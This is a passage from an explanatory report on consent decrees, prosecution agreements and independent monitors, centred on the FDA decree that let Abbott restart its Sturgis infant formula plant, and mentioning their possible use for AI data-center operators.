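# Consent Decrees and Independent Monitors as Conditions for Continued Operation, and Their Use for AI Data Centers

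## Consent decrees and monitorships: the basic forms

A consent decree is a court order whose terms both sides of a lawsuit have agreed to. The court can enforce it and later modify it. American governments use consent decrees and several similar kinds of settlement when a company has broken the law but closing it would hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as patients who depend on a product or households served by a power line. The company accepts conditions and in return keeps operating or restarts. A government could face the same problem with a compute operator, a company that runs a large data center to train or serve AI models, because a shutdown would also hurt customers who broke no law.

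One common condition is a monitor, an outside person or firm that checks whether the company is keeping its promises and reports to the government or the court. The arrangement (mandate, access, reports, term and exit) is called a monitorship. Winston Taylor's *Building Trust From Day One* (2026), a law firm's guide to the work, describes the monitor as neither the company's employee nor the government's agent, although the government appoints and oversees the monitor and the company pays. Attorney-client privilege does not cover what the company tells the monitor, though agreements often keep the monitor's reports confidential. The monitor writes a work plan, collects documents, visits sites, and then reports and recommends changes, while management continues to run the company. Federal food and drug cases often use an independent expert, who must inspect a plant and certify in a signed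 statement that it meets stated requirements before production may resume.

### Five legal forms

This kind of supervision can be based on five legal instruments. They place many of the same requirements on the company and differ mostly in who can act when it violates them.

| Form | Who approves it | Who enforces it | What happens on breach | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil consent decree | The government, the company and a judge | The court, usually when the government asks | Contempt of court, plus any daily sums the decree sets | On its end date, or when the court lifts it |
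| Probation after a guilty plea | A judge, at sentencing | The sentencing judge, with the probation office | The judge tightens or extends probation, or resentences the company | When the term runs out (five years at most for a felony) |
| Deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) | Prosecutors and the company; a judge agrees only to stop the trial clock | Prosecutors | Prosecutors take the filed charge to trial | Prosecutors drop the charge at the end of the term |
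| Non-prosecution agreement (NPA) | Prosecutors and the company | Prosecutors | Prosecutors may file charges | The term runs out and no charge follows |
| Agency order | The agency, often with the company's consent | The agency, sometimes through a court | Civil penalties, or loss of a license or permission | On its end date, or when the agency lifts it |

Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a criminal charge and promise to drop it later if the company complies with the agreement. A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) contains much the same promises, but no charge is pending, so no judge oversees a case. Boeing entered a DPA in 2021 and an NPA in 2025. Prosecutors normally reserve the right to decide whether the company has breached the agreement, and the company normally signs a statement of facts that it may not later contradict. A company that breached would therefore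 have little chance of winning at trial. But the threat of prosecution is less credible because the company knows that the government has already chosen once not to pursue a conviction, often because of the harm it would do to the business.

The Department of Justice's *Monitor Selection Process* (2023) requires any monitor in its environmental prosecutors' cases to be a condition of probation, set out in the plea agreement or the judgment and never in a side agreement. This is presumably because the judge overseeing probation can then enforce the monitor's mandate directly.

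Agency orders are harder to generalize about because each agency has only the powers its statute gives it. Where a company needs a license to operate, the agency may have stop authority, the power to order operations to stop immediately without first going to court. The other four forms don't include that power automatically, but the parties to a decree can add it.

### What a judge can do with a decree

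The parties to a civil case do most of their bargaining before a judge sees anything. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the usual sequence in *United States v. City of Hialeah*, a case about discrimination in city hiring. The Justice Department and the city settled and wrote the settlement into a proposed decree. Then, on 7 June 1994, the Department filed its complaint and both sides asked the judge to approve the decree.

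The judge's review at that point is limited, as *SEC v. Citigroup Global Markets*, decided in 2014 by the federal appeals court in New York, illustrates. A trial judge had refused to sign a $285 million settlement between the bank and the securities regulator, largely because the bank admitted nothing and he felt unable to tell what had happened. The appeals court overturned the refusal, holding that a judge's job does not include establishing whether the accusations are true. A judge should ask whether the decree is lawful, whether its terms are clear, whether it resolves the claims in the complaint, and whether the parties colluded improperly. If the decree includes an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something), the judge also asks whether it would harm the public interest.

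Once a judge signs a consent decree, it has the force of a court order. A company that breaks an ordinary contract owes damages, but a company that disobeys a decree faces contempt, the court's power to punish or coerce a party that defies its order. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance, so the judge might fine the company for each day until it complies. Criminal contempt punishes past defiance and requires the procedural protections of a criminal case. Courts will not hold a company in contempt if the order's wording leaves fair doubt about what it required, which is one reason decrees run to dozens of pages of detail. Some decrees also set liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance for each day or instance of breach, so that the government does not have to argue over how much harm the breach did.

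The Supreme Court's *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) is the leading case on what happens when facts change during a decree that lasts for years. A court had found conditions at a Massachusetts jail unconstitutional, and the county agreed to build a new one with single cells for people awaiting trial. Construction ran late, and the number of inmates outgrew the projections. In 1985 the trial court relaxed the decree to allow a bigger building, as long as every inmate still got a single cell. The sheriff then asked for permission to put two men in a cell, which the inmates opposed.

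A party that wants to modify a decree must first show a significant change in the facts or the law. According to the Supreme Court, changed facts may justify modification if they make compliance substantially more onerous, or if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable. The new terms must then fit the changed circumstances and go no further. A party ordinarily cannot rely on events that it actually anticipated when it signed. A company that expects to rebuild its plant or triple its output during the term should therefore address those plans in the decree, because it may get no relief afterwards.

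It was uncertain for some time how far *Rufo* helps companies. The case concerned the reform of a public institution, and it replaced a much stricter standard under which a party had to show "grievous wrong". Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found the lower courts divided over whether the flexible standard extended to other decrees, including the antitrust decrees that bind private firms. This matters most for a permanent injunction, which lasts until the court lifts it. Abbott restarted an infant formula plant in 2022 under a decree of this type.

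### Why a decree needs a legal claim behind it

Parties can agree to many things in a consent decree, but their agreement cannot create a case where none exists. The Supreme Court case *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), which lawyers usually call *Local No. 93*, began when an organization of Black and Hispanic firefighters sued Cleveland for discrimination. The city agreed to a decree on promotions. The firefighters' union, which had joined the case, objected that the decree gave more than a court could have ordered after a trial.

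The Court held that this was allowed, within limits. A decree must resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, fall within the general scope of the case made in the complaint, and further the aims of the law on which the complaint is based. Within those limits, the parties may agree to more than the plaintiff could have won. So a decree can place an outside expert in a plant even if no statute mentions outside experts, as long as the government has a plausible claim that the company violated a statute the expert's work would help it satisfy. The government cannot file a case just because it thinks a facility is dangerous; it must name a law that the operator has broken or is about to break. This is probably the hardest legal requirement to meet in the case of a compute operator, and it applies even if the operator is willing to sign.

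The Supreme Court also ruled against the union on another point, holding that an outside party that joins the case may present evidence and object to a decree but cannot block it by withholding consent. The decree imposed no duties on the union. Customers or neighbors of a supervised company who joined the case would likewise have the right to be heard but could not veto a decree.

### Why judges have little say over DPAs

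The argument for similar review of a DPA rests on the Speedy Trial Act, which applies because a charge is pending in court. The Act requires a prompt trial once prosecutors have filed a charge, but it lets the parties pause that deadline while a company shows good conduct under an agreement with prosecutors, "with the approval of the court". Some judges read those words as allowing them to examine the agreement.

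*United States v. Fokker Services*, decided in 2016 by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., mostly ruled out that reading. Fokker, a Dutch aerospace company, had told American authorities about its sales to Iran, Sudan and Burma and negotiated an 18-month DPA. The trial judge refused to suspend the trial deadline. He thought the terms were far too lenient and said he would have expected, among other things, a monitor reporting to both the court and the government. The appeals court overturned his decision, holding that the executive branch decides whether to bring or drop charges, and that a judge may check only whether the agreement is a genuine attempt to let the defendant show good conduct rather than a way to evade the trial deadline.

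In 2017 the New York appeals court took a similar view of the years after signing. In a case about the bank HSBC, it held that a trial judge had no general power to supervise how the parties carried out a DPA without some showing of impropriety. A monitor under a DPA therefore answers to prosecutors, and normally has nobody else to turn to if they lose interest. A judge has even less basis for supervising an NPA.

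### How the Justice Department decides whether to impose a monitor

This makes the Justice Department's own policy unusually important in criminal cases. *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), a history of that policy by the law firm Morgan Lewis, starts in 2008, when Acting Deputy Attorney General Craig Morford issued a memo in response to growing scrutiny of how monitors were selected. He told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits to the company and the public against the cost and the effect on the company's operations. He also required each part of the Department to set up a committee to vet candidates. Supplements in 2009 and 2010 added detail to the selection procedure and addressed disputes between monitors and companies.

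Brian Benczkowski, head of the Criminal Division, made the next revision in October 2018. He wanted monitors only where there was a "demonstrable need", which Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Announces Changes in Corporate Monitorship Policy* described as raising the internal hurdles for prosecutors who wanted one. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco took a more permissive tone in October 2021, announcing that prosecutors were free to require a monitor whenever appropriate. Her September 2022 memo set out ten factors and no presumption for or against a monitor. The Criminal Division then adopted that position in its own rules, though *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Polite, 2023) described the substance as "much the same" as Benczkowski's.

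The numbers seem to support Polite's description. By Winston Taylor's count, the Department's Fraud Section imposed one monitorship in 2021, five in 2022, none in 2023, none in 2024 and one in 2025. These are small totals from one section of the Department. Still, the two years with no new monitors came under a policy that was supposed to be more open to monitorships, so the memos are at best a loose guide to practice.

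The current test dates from 12 May 2025. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, told prosecutors to consider four things:

1. The risk that the company will again commit crimes that significantly affect U.S. interests.
2. Whether another government body, such as the company's main regulator, can do the supervising.
3. The state of the compliance program and the company's culture at the time of the settlement.
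4. Whether the company has tested its controls and can keep testing and updating them itself.

The second factor can count for or against a monitor. A monitor is unnecessary if a regulator can provide enough oversight, but a company that committed its crimes while under that regulator's oversight is a stronger candidate for one. A company in a field with no real safety regulator would presumably be a stronger candidate too. In every corporate settlement, the Division already requires company leaders to certify at the end, under penalty of law, that the compliance program is effective. Galeotti regarded that certification as a powerful incentive in itself and asked what a monitor would add to it.

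When prosecutors do impose a monitor, the memo requires the agreement to cap hourly rates. With the first work plan, the monitor must submit a budget for the whole job, including the team's size and expected hours. Before each phase, the monitor sends an updated estimate, which the Criminal Division must approve, and can receive more than the approved amount only with written permission. The company, the monitor and the government must also meet at least twice a year, partly to catch overreach. Morgan Lewis saw these rules as the end of what some people had called a "blank check", since companies had been wary of complaining about fees and the government had been reluctant to interfere. The risk is that a monitor who finds something unexpected must ask for money before following it up, and the company will see that request, either at a meeting or in a budget.

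Within about 20 business days of signing, the company proposes three to five candidates for monitor and names its favorite. It certifies that it will not hire the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends, and the candidates certify that they have no ties to the company. Prosecutors interview all the candidates and recommend one to a standing committee of four, which includes an ethics official. The head of the Criminal Division reviews the committee's choice but cannot pick or veto a monitor alone, and the Deputy Attorney General's office makes the final decision. *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025) sets out a similar process for antitrust prosecutors, with three candidates.

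The Justice Department aims to finish selecting a monitor within 60 business days, which may be optimistic. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Monitorships Delayed as Justice Department Vets Picks* (2022) found three companies still without monitors four to nine months after they settled, in part because officials had rejected some of the companies' nominees. If a plant is already running again, a monitor could be most useful during those months.

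### Changes in 2026

The Department went further on 10 March 2026, when it issued its first corporate enforcement policy for all criminal matters. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes three paths. A company that reports its own misconduct before the Department knows of it, cooperates fully and repairs the damage can normally avoid charges. A company that reports and cooperates but doesn't meet every condition, for instance because prosecutors already knew, gets an NPA of under three years, a reduced fine and no monitor. Prosecutors have discretion over all other cases, where new criminal monitorships can still arise. The Antitrust Division is an exception and keeps its own leniency scheme, according to Mondaq's *2026 Mid-Year Update On DOJ Corporate And White Collar Enforcement* (2026). *How DOJ Is Approaching Monitorship After Signaling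 Limits* (Chemerinsky and McCarthy, 2026) also interprets the policy as confining monitors to limited circumstances.

A new National Fraud Enforcement Division took over several Criminal Division units in April 2026, and on 1 October it issued Directive 26-12. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Announces New Directive Centralizing Corporate Enforcement*, the directive gives the division's Corporate Enforcement Section primary responsibility for judging whether companies comply with their criminal settlements. Government staff therefore do part of a monitor's work, presumably with less time inside each company. Galeotti's memo covers Criminal Division personnel, and it is unclear whether prosecutors who have moved to the new division still follow it. The National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* (2026) reports that every part of the Department now has a public policy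 on selecting monitors, and that settlements must explain why they do or do not include a monitor, whichever office has the case.

This retreat has largely not extended to civil cases. Owen (2026), in *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships*, acknowledges that the Department ended several criminal monitorships early, but counts ten civil antitrust settlements since May 2025, six of which allow the government to appoint a monitor. Owen works for a firm that sells monitoring services, so his confidence about future demand warrants some skepticism. His explanation for why civil settlements still provide for monitors is plausible, though. Usually no regulator is watching the company after a civil antitrust settlement, so the Antitrust Division must either check compliance itself or have someone appointed to do it.

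## Abbott: restarting an infant formula plant under a court order

Abbott Laboratories, which makes Similac, closed its infant formula plant in Sturgis, Michigan, in February 2022. The plant had been producing about 20% of the country's formula, according to ProPublica, and its closure set off a nationwide shortage. Three months later Abbott agreed to a consent decree that let it reopen the plant in two stages, supervised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 33-page decree specifies who must test, certify or approve what before production can start.

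### How the plant came to close

In 2021 a former employee told FDA that workers at the Sturgis plant cleaned carelessly, falsified records and released untested formula. Abbott says it had dismissed the employee for serious violations of its food safety policies, and that FDA's criminal investigators did not find the complaint credible. Around the same time, FDA was investigating the cases of four infants who had fallen ill after drinking formula from the plant. Its inspectors arrived on 31 January 2022 and found standing water, leaking valves and *Cronobacter sakazakii*, a bacterium that can live in dry food and cause deadly sepsis or meningitis in infants. On 17 February FDA warned parents not to use certain powders from the plant, and Abbott recalled them and stopped production. *FDA Provides New Updates on Activities to Mitigate Infant Formula Supply Challenges* (2022), an FDA statement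 released by the White House, describes the recall and the halt in production as voluntary.

Abbott and FDA give different impressions of how far *Cronobacter* had spread. In *An Update on Our Sturgis Facility and a Misleading ProPublica Story* (2025), Abbott stresses that FDA found the bacterium in only four places in a 788,000-square-foot building, and that none of them touched formula. But according to the inspection findings that FDA (2022) gave the site director, Abbott's own follow-up tests detected it 20 times from 6 February onward, including in "high care" production areas, where hygiene matters most.

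Nobody has proved that the formula made any infant ill. Legaspi's *Abbott to pay S$489m to settle infant formula allegations* reports that federal health officials linked it to four infants who were hospitalized, two of whom died. By Abbott's account, genetic sequencing was possible for only two infants, and neither infant's strain matched those found in the plant. The institutions that tested the other infants did not keep or provide samples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later found no definitive link, but the evidence is probably too limited to rule the formula out.

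Under federal food law, food is adulterated if a company makes it in insanitary conditions that may have contaminated it. The condition of the building was therefore enough to give the government the legal claim that every consent decree needs, and the government did not have to prove a link.

Meanwhile, the shortage was getting worse. Abbott says it had warned FDA that a long shutdown would cause one. FDA's most complete data showed stores stocking nearly 80% of their usual range of formulas in the week ending 8 May, but specialty products were harder to replace, and some infants with metabolic disorders could not safely drink anything else. In one survey, mostly of low-income families, nearly half the parents reported at least one unsafe feeding practice, such as watering formula down. Chapman reports in *Abbott agrees to settlement over closure of largest baby formula plant* that the federal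 government eased import rules, airlifted formula from Europe and used emergency powers to support domestic production.

On 16 May 2022 the US Department of Justice filed its complaint together with a decree that Abbott had already accepted. *Justice Department Files Complaint And Proposed Consent Decree* lists three managers as defendants alongside the company (a vice-president for quality assurance, the plant's director of quality and its site director), which made each of them personally answerable to the court. The director of quality, Keenan Gale, stayed on, and FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* (2024), which covers an inspection in late 2023, gives his title as the plant's consent decree quality assurance director. Being answerable to the court gave him a strong personal reason to make the decree work, although some people might have preferred a newcomer in that job.

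### Specialty formula first

The *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2022) prohibits Abbott from making powdered formula at Sturgis unless it meets conditions. In the version the parties filed on 16 May, these conditions differ for specialty and ordinary formula. All deadlines are in business days, so "20 days" means about four weeks.

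Paragraph 8 covers powders for infants with metabolic disorders, low birth weight or other unusual medical needs, and similar products for older patients. To resume making these, Abbott had to hire an independent expert and give FDA the expert's name and qualifications within two days. Abbott and the expert had to verify together that the plant's procedures for drying out equipment worked, since bacteria multiply where water remains after cleaning. Abbott then had to clean, sanitize and dry the production areas and test them for pathogens. Before starting production, it had to send FDA the expert's report that these steps were complete, but it did not have to wait for FDA to approve the report.

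Once production was under way, Abbott could ship a lot only after a qualified person in its quality department had reviewed the lot's records and test results and certified to FDA in writing that it met all specifications. Abbott could limit production to certain equipment, as long as cleaning elsewhere in the building did not contaminate it. Where feasible, Abbott had to set production priorities to minimize disruption to the market.

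FDA thus accepted a less thorough check before restart for the products whose absence was most dangerous. This is worrying because the infants who drank these products were also the most medically fragile. The certificates for each lot were presumably meant to make up for the lack of prior approval, but Abbott's own staff signed them.

### Full certification for ordinary formula

Paragraph 9 sets much stricter conditions for ordinary infant formula, which accounts for most of the market:

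1. Abbott had to comply with the specialty conditions continuously and put the whole plant into a sanitary state.
2. The expert had to review every deficiency that FDA had listed in March 2022, and all records of *Cronobacter* or *Salmonella* at the plant since September 2019.
3. The expert had to review, and where necessary rewrite, four documents: the sanitation plan, the plan for testing the building, the plan for testing the product and the staff training program.
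4. The expert had to inspect the entire plant and certify to FDA that Abbott had corrected each deficiency and that the plant complied with the law.
5. A person at Abbott with direct knowledge of the facts had to sign an affidavit of compliance.
6. FDA had to agree in writing to the four documents.

The expert had to send a detailed report to Abbott and FDA at the same time, within 15 days after the inspection. The certification also had to cover any contamination found during specialty production, so that production was in effect a small trial of the plant before Abbott asked to use all of it.

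FDA had 20 days to review the four documents and could take another 20. If it rejected one, it had to explain why, and Abbott could revise and resubmit until FDA was satisfied. If FDA missed its deadline, Abbott still could not start. Some permit systems treat a missed deadline as approval, but the decree rules this out in a sentence that appears five times: "In no circumstance shall FDA's silence be construed as a substitute for written notification." An understaffed agency could therefore keep the plant closed without making a decision, and Abbott accepted that risk when it signed.

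### What happens when a test is positive

If a test finds *Cronobacter* or *Salmonella* in finished or partly made formula, Abbott must stop production without waiting for an order, though it may finish the batch in progress. Within 24 hours it must send FDA the result and a written statement that production has stopped. It must then dispose of the affected batch, trace the source of the contamination and fix the problem. FDA has 15 days to answer a request to restart and can take 15 more. The plant stays idle until FDA agrees in writing.

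Because the stop is automatic, nobody at Abbott or FDA has to argue that a particular result is serious enough to justify the lost production. That argument would be hard to make for managers under pressure to meet a target, and might be for officials during a shortage.

If bacteria turn up elsewhere in the building, production can continue, but Abbott must clean and sample more intensively, investigate the source, and report any *Cronobacter sakazakii* to FDA within 24 hours. Most swabs must come from areas close to the surfaces that touch formula, so that Abbott has a chance to catch contamination before it reaches the product. Abbott must also test finished formula from the beginning, middle and end of each lot.

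These rules work only if workers take the samples. If a worker skips a swab, no positive result can trigger a report or stop production.

Outside audits are one safeguard against this. Under paragraph 11(K), an independent auditor had to inspect the plant within six months of the restart of ordinary production. Further audits follow at least every six months for a year and then annually for three years. The auditor sends each report to Abbott and FDA at the same time, within seven days of finishing. Abbott normally has ten days to correct any violation, and the auditor must then check the correction and report to FDA on it. FDA can demand more frequent audits, or extend the cycle if an audit finds a violation.

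FDA also has the right to enter the plant at any time without notice, take samples and photographs, and copy records. Abbott pays for these inspections, at a rate that started at $105.46 an hour per inspector.

### The independence of the expert

Abbott chooses the expert without needing FDA's approval. The expert must have no personal or financial ties to Abbott except the contract itself and "other consulting or testing work for Abbott Nutrition", so a firm that already earned a good deal from Abbott could qualify. Abbott may also dismiss the expert if it tells FDA within five days and immediately hires a qualified replacement. The Justice Department's rules for choosing criminal monitors are stricter.

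The auditor may be the same person or firm as the expert, so whoever rewrote the sanitation plan and certified the plant can later judge whether the plan is working. That auditor has an incentive to keep the client and to defend earlier advice.

IEH Laboratories and Consulting Group seems to have done both kinds of work, since ProPublica reports that Abbott hired it to improve its processes and that it also audits the plant. Abbott says that the outside consultancy has several people at Sturgis every week, who walk the floor and attend managers' meetings, and has carried out four full audits since January 2023. In an interview given at Abbott's request, IEH's co-founder, Mansour Samadpour, told ProPublica that earlier audits had raised concerns about staff not following procedures, but that the audit in early 2025 had not. He declined to give details of the earlier concerns, and neither company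 would provide a copy of the latest audit.

Consultants who are in the plant every week will learn which pipes leak and which shifts cut corners, problems an annual visitor could easily miss. Sending reports to FDA and Abbott at the same time also makes it harder for Abbott to soften the findings before the agency reads them. But FDA is the only party that is both informed and financially independent of Abbott, so the arrangement depends heavily on how closely FDA reads the reports.

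### FDA's power to stop the plant

Abbott chose to close the plant in February 2022, but paragraph 13 of the decree lets FDA order a shutdown in future. FDA can order Abbott to stop making or shipping powdered products, recall what it has sold, destroy its stock, or do anything else that FDA considers necessary to protect public health. FDA may base an order on an inspection, a sample, an auditor's report or any other information. It can act without finding a violation if it determines that Abbott must do more to achieve compliance. After a stop, Abbott can resume production only when FDA states in writing that the company appears to be in compliance.

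Under paragraph 14, Abbott's right to object to an FDA order depends on how urgent FDA considers the problem. Normally Abbott has ten days to accept an order or explain why it disagrees, and it can propose an alternative. FDA then affirms, changes or withdraws the order and gives its reasons. If FDA affirms it, Abbott must carry it out immediately. If the order states that the matter raises a significant public health concern, this process does not apply and Abbott must obey on receipt. In either case, Abbott can challenge the order in court but must keep obeying it during the case unless the judge suspends it.

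A challenge would probably fail. Paragraph 25 has the judge review FDA's decisions under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, which American courts commonly apply to government agencies. Roughly, the judge upholds a decision if FDA considered the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation, even if the judge would have decided differently. The judge may look only at the written record FDA had when it made the decision, and neither side can demand documents or testimony from the other.

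When the government seeks an injunction against an unwilling company, it has to persuade a judge first, and the plant may keep running in the meantime. Under this decree, the plant stands idle while Abbott tries to persuade the judge. Delay therefore hurts Abbott, which gives it a strong reason to fix a problem rather than litigate over it.

However, the decree limits what Abbott can do and places hardly any duty on FDA to act. Parents and plant workers can complain to the agency, but the decree gives them no way to make it use its powers. FDA would also find those powers difficult to use if doing so meant another shortage. Regulators have this same loss of leverage over any essential supplier.

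### Daily damages and the way out

Paragraph 23 sets liquidated damages of $30,000 for each business day that a violation continues, up to $5 million a year. A single violation would reach the cap after 167 business days, or about eight months, and further violations that year would add nothing. The government could still go to court for contempt, and if Abbott lost, it would also have to pay the government's legal costs. But $5 million a year is a small sum for a company that later agreed to pay $385 million to settle a related lawsuit, so the threat of closure must have been a much stronger incentive.

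The decree has no end date. Under paragraph 28, Abbott must operate for at least 60 months after the restart of ordinary production before it can notify FDA that it wants to be released. If FDA judges that Abbott has complied continuously for that long, Abbott can ask the court to lift the decree, and the government will not oppose the request. Five years is therefore the minimum for this route, although Claims Journal's *Abbott to Pay $385 Million to End US Claims Over Infant Formula* (2026) describes the decree as giving FDA oversight of the plant for five years.

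The waiting period before Abbott can ask for release probably began in the second half of 2022. The first audit was due within six months after ordinary production restarted, and four audits between January 2023 and early 2025 fit the required schedule. If so, Abbott could ask for release in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. FDA might consider that too soon, because its inspectors found violations in December 2022.

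### What inspectors and workers have found since

Abbott restarted production of specialty formula in early June 2022. In mid-June a storm flooded parts of the plant, and Abbott had to stop again to clean up. An FDA inspection that ended on 12 July led to no action.

The inspection that ended on 16 December 2022 went less well. RegDataLab's *Abbott Laboratories*, which draws on FDA data, lists four citations concerning workers' protective clothing, the cleanliness of the building, contamination controls, and complaint handling. ProPublica reports that inspectors found six times when employees had cleaned up a leak without taking the swabs that the plant's procedures required. They also found what looked like insects and dust near production equipment. The inspection ended seven months after Abbott accepted the decree, and some of the problems resembled those that had led to the shutdown.

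FDA classified the result as "Voluntary Action Indicated", meaning it left Abbott to correct the problems without formal enforcement. Patrick Stone, a former FDA inspector, told ProPublica that the agency should have been much tougher. It is hard to judge from outside whether he is right, since closing the plant over missed swabs would have removed formula from shelves only months after the shortage. Abbott says it has addressed all the observations from that inspection.

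FDA's later inspections had better results. RegDataLab lists five between June 2023 and April 2025, all classified "No Action Indicated". In April 2025 ProPublica found ten completed inspections under the decree in FDA's records, while Abbott counted twelve.

That month ProPublica published allegations from current and former workers that staff took shortcuts in cleaning and testing, left leaks unrepaired and sometimes skipped required swabs. The workers also said there was pressure to increase production and retaliation against people who complained. One worker had written to FDA in February 2025 about "persistent leaks" and sweetener oozing from a pipe and piling up on a tank. None of the workers wanted to be named, because they feared repercussions from Abbott's management.

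Abbott called the allegations untrue or misleading and denied retaliating against anyone. It said it had added more than 300 staff and invested $60 million. It also said it took over 10,000 swabs in a typical month and tested six times as many finished samples for *Cronobacter* as federal rules required. It argued that leaks were inevitable in a building with miles of pipes, and that the plant had a team that contained them and tested the area.

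Abbott did confirm part of one allegation, that an employee had used a piece of cardboard to guide coconut oil into a tank in May 2024. Workers said the cardboard came from a trash bin. Abbott denied this but acknowledged that using the cardboard was outside its quality process. It said this happened before pasteurization and that samples from 900 cans tested negative. According to ProPublica, a weeks-long FDA inspection was under way at the time. The inspection that ended on 21 May produced no action.

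Five days after ProPublica's story, Abbott announced that FDA had finished a 19-day inspection on 4 April 2025 without issuing any written observations. Abbott said the inspectors had looked into the issues raised in the complaint to the agency. State inspectors also found nothing to cite in a two-day visit. The FDA inspection is the best available evidence against the workers' account, because it was long and the inspectors had a specific complaint to follow up. But it can't show what workers did on other days, and a swab missed months earlier would be hard to detect.

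The plant's earlier record is a reason to be cautious about clean inspections. Abbott's list shows twelve inspections between June 2012 and May 2019 in which FDA made no observations. The Justice Department later accused Abbott of causing false claims to be submitted to public programs, from January 2018 onward, for formula made in substandard conditions. Two of the twelve inspections, in September 2018 and May 2019, fell within that period. Either the Department exaggerated or the inspectors missed a good deal, which could happen again. However, FDA now receives weekly and monthly test results from the plant, which should make serious problems harder to hide.

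FDA's own capacity is another concern. The HHS inspector general's audit, *The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), examined how the agency had handled Sturgis. In 2025 the administration cut 3,500 jobs at FDA, though officials said this would not affect inspectors. The new acting head of its food division, Kyle Diamantas, had previously defended Abbott in a lawsuit over formula for premature babies. There is no public evidence that any of this changed the supervision of Sturgis. But the decree reserves nearly every decision for FDA, so it would be less effective if the agency were weakened.

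In 2024, under supervision, Abbott made 41% less formula at Sturgis than in 2021. The company cited this figure as evidence that it was not sacrificing quality for volume. That is a reasonable argument, but we can't tell from the figure alone how much of the drop came from the decree's requirements and how much from lost customers or a decision to use other plants. Workers told ProPublica that at a meeting in February 2025, a senior manager asked them to improve profit margins by producing more or discarding less.

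### Cases about conduct before the decree

The Justice Department had also opened a criminal investigation of the plant, which Abbott confirmed in 2023. Lynch (2026) reported in *Baby formula maker Abbott Labs to pay nearly $385 million* that prosecutors wanted to bring felony charges, with the support of the head of the Criminal Division, but the Department's senior leaders refused to let the case proceed. By 30 June 2026, the trade press had reported that the investigation was over (Best, 2026, *US criminal probe into Abbott infant-formula plant closed*). Senator Adam Schiff then opened an inquiry into the decision, according to CBS News' *Schiff launches inquiry into DOJ's closure of probe into Abbott Labs* (2026).

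On 14 September 2026 Abbott agreed to pay $384,999,040 to settle a civil case, without admitting fault. Three employees had started the case in 2022 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. The federal government joined the case in November 2025. About $349 million of the settlement goes to the federal government and $36 million to states. The three employees will receive $69 million.

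The government alleged that water from the leaking roof regularly dripped over equipment at Sturgis and that Abbott's leaders knew of the danger. According to Legaspi, the complaint described umbrellas that workers had put up to divert the water. It also described cracks in the dryers that turn liquid formula into powder, and accused Abbott of deliberately avoiding some tests and withholding positive results from FDA. Legaspi writes that Abbott promised in the decree to replace the roof, but the decree required only a plan assessing whether buildings and equipment needed repair, due within four months of FDA's agreement to the sanitation and testing plans.

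This settlement mostly concerns events before the decree, so it does not prove that the decree failed. The US Department of Justice's *Abbott Agrees to Pay Over $384M to Settle Allegations* (2026) gives the period as January 2018 to December 2022, and only the last seven and a half months came after the decree. Those dates are when the claims reached public programs, so some of the formula may have been made earlier. The main evidence about conduct under the decree is therefore FDA's inspections, the unpublished audits and the workers' accounts.

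The settlement also covers products from an Abbott plant in Casa Grande, Arizona, whereas the decree applies only to Sturgis. A separate lawsuit by shareholders may extend some safeguards to other plants and keep others in place longer at Sturgis, without any new finding by FDA. In *Lead Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval*, Gilden, Speirs, Miller and colleagues (2026) asked a court in March 2026 to approve a deal under which Abbott would spend $40 million on improvements at Sturgis over five years. Abbott would also keep the decree's sanitation and testing plans in force until the end of 2028, which could be more than a year after FDA's supervision ends. All of Abbott's American powdered formula plants would use the same procedure to test finished product for *Cronobacter*.

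### Two other FDA decrees: Genzyme and Ranbaxy

FDA had used decrees with outside experts before, and two of them dealt differently with problems that also arise at Sturgis. Genzyme, a maker of drugs for rare genetic diseases, accepted one in 2010 after contamination at its Boston plant. Like Abbott, it supplied patients who had few alternatives, so closing the plant until every repair was complete would have seriously harmed them. The Genzyme decree let production continue during a long program of repairs, set milestones for that work, and required payments if the company fell behind.

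Abbott's decree put most of the pressure on the company at the beginning, because it could not sell ordinary formula until it had satisfied both the expert and FDA. That works well when a plant is already closed. If a plant has to keep running, the regulator cannot withhold permission to restart, and the company might put off expensive repairs for years. Making the company pay for delay gives it a reason to finish, provided the payments exceed what it saves by delaying.

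Ranbaxy, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, accepted its decree in 2012. Its main problem was unreliable data, including test results it had submitted to win approval for its drugs. Because an inspection of the factory alone could have missed the fraud, the decree required outside experts to audit the data itself. FDA later extended the decree to more of the company's plants after finding violations there. Abbott's decree has no comparable way to add the Casa Grande plant. An auditor examines methods and controls at the plant the decree does cover, but Abbott's own staff still run the daily tests that would trigger a stop.

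## Millstone: outside verification before a nuclear plant could restart

Nobody may run a reactor at Millstone, a three-reactor site in Waterford, Connecticut, without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC could therefore act without a court, unlike the FDA, which needed a judge to sign the decree before it could supervise Abbott. In 1996 the NRC issued two orders to the licensee, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, part of Northeast Utilities. One required outside engineers to check the design of each reactor, and the other required an outside overseer to watch how Northeast treated employees who raised safety concerns. Northeast had to satisfy the NRC on both before a reactor could restart.

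### Why the reactors were idle

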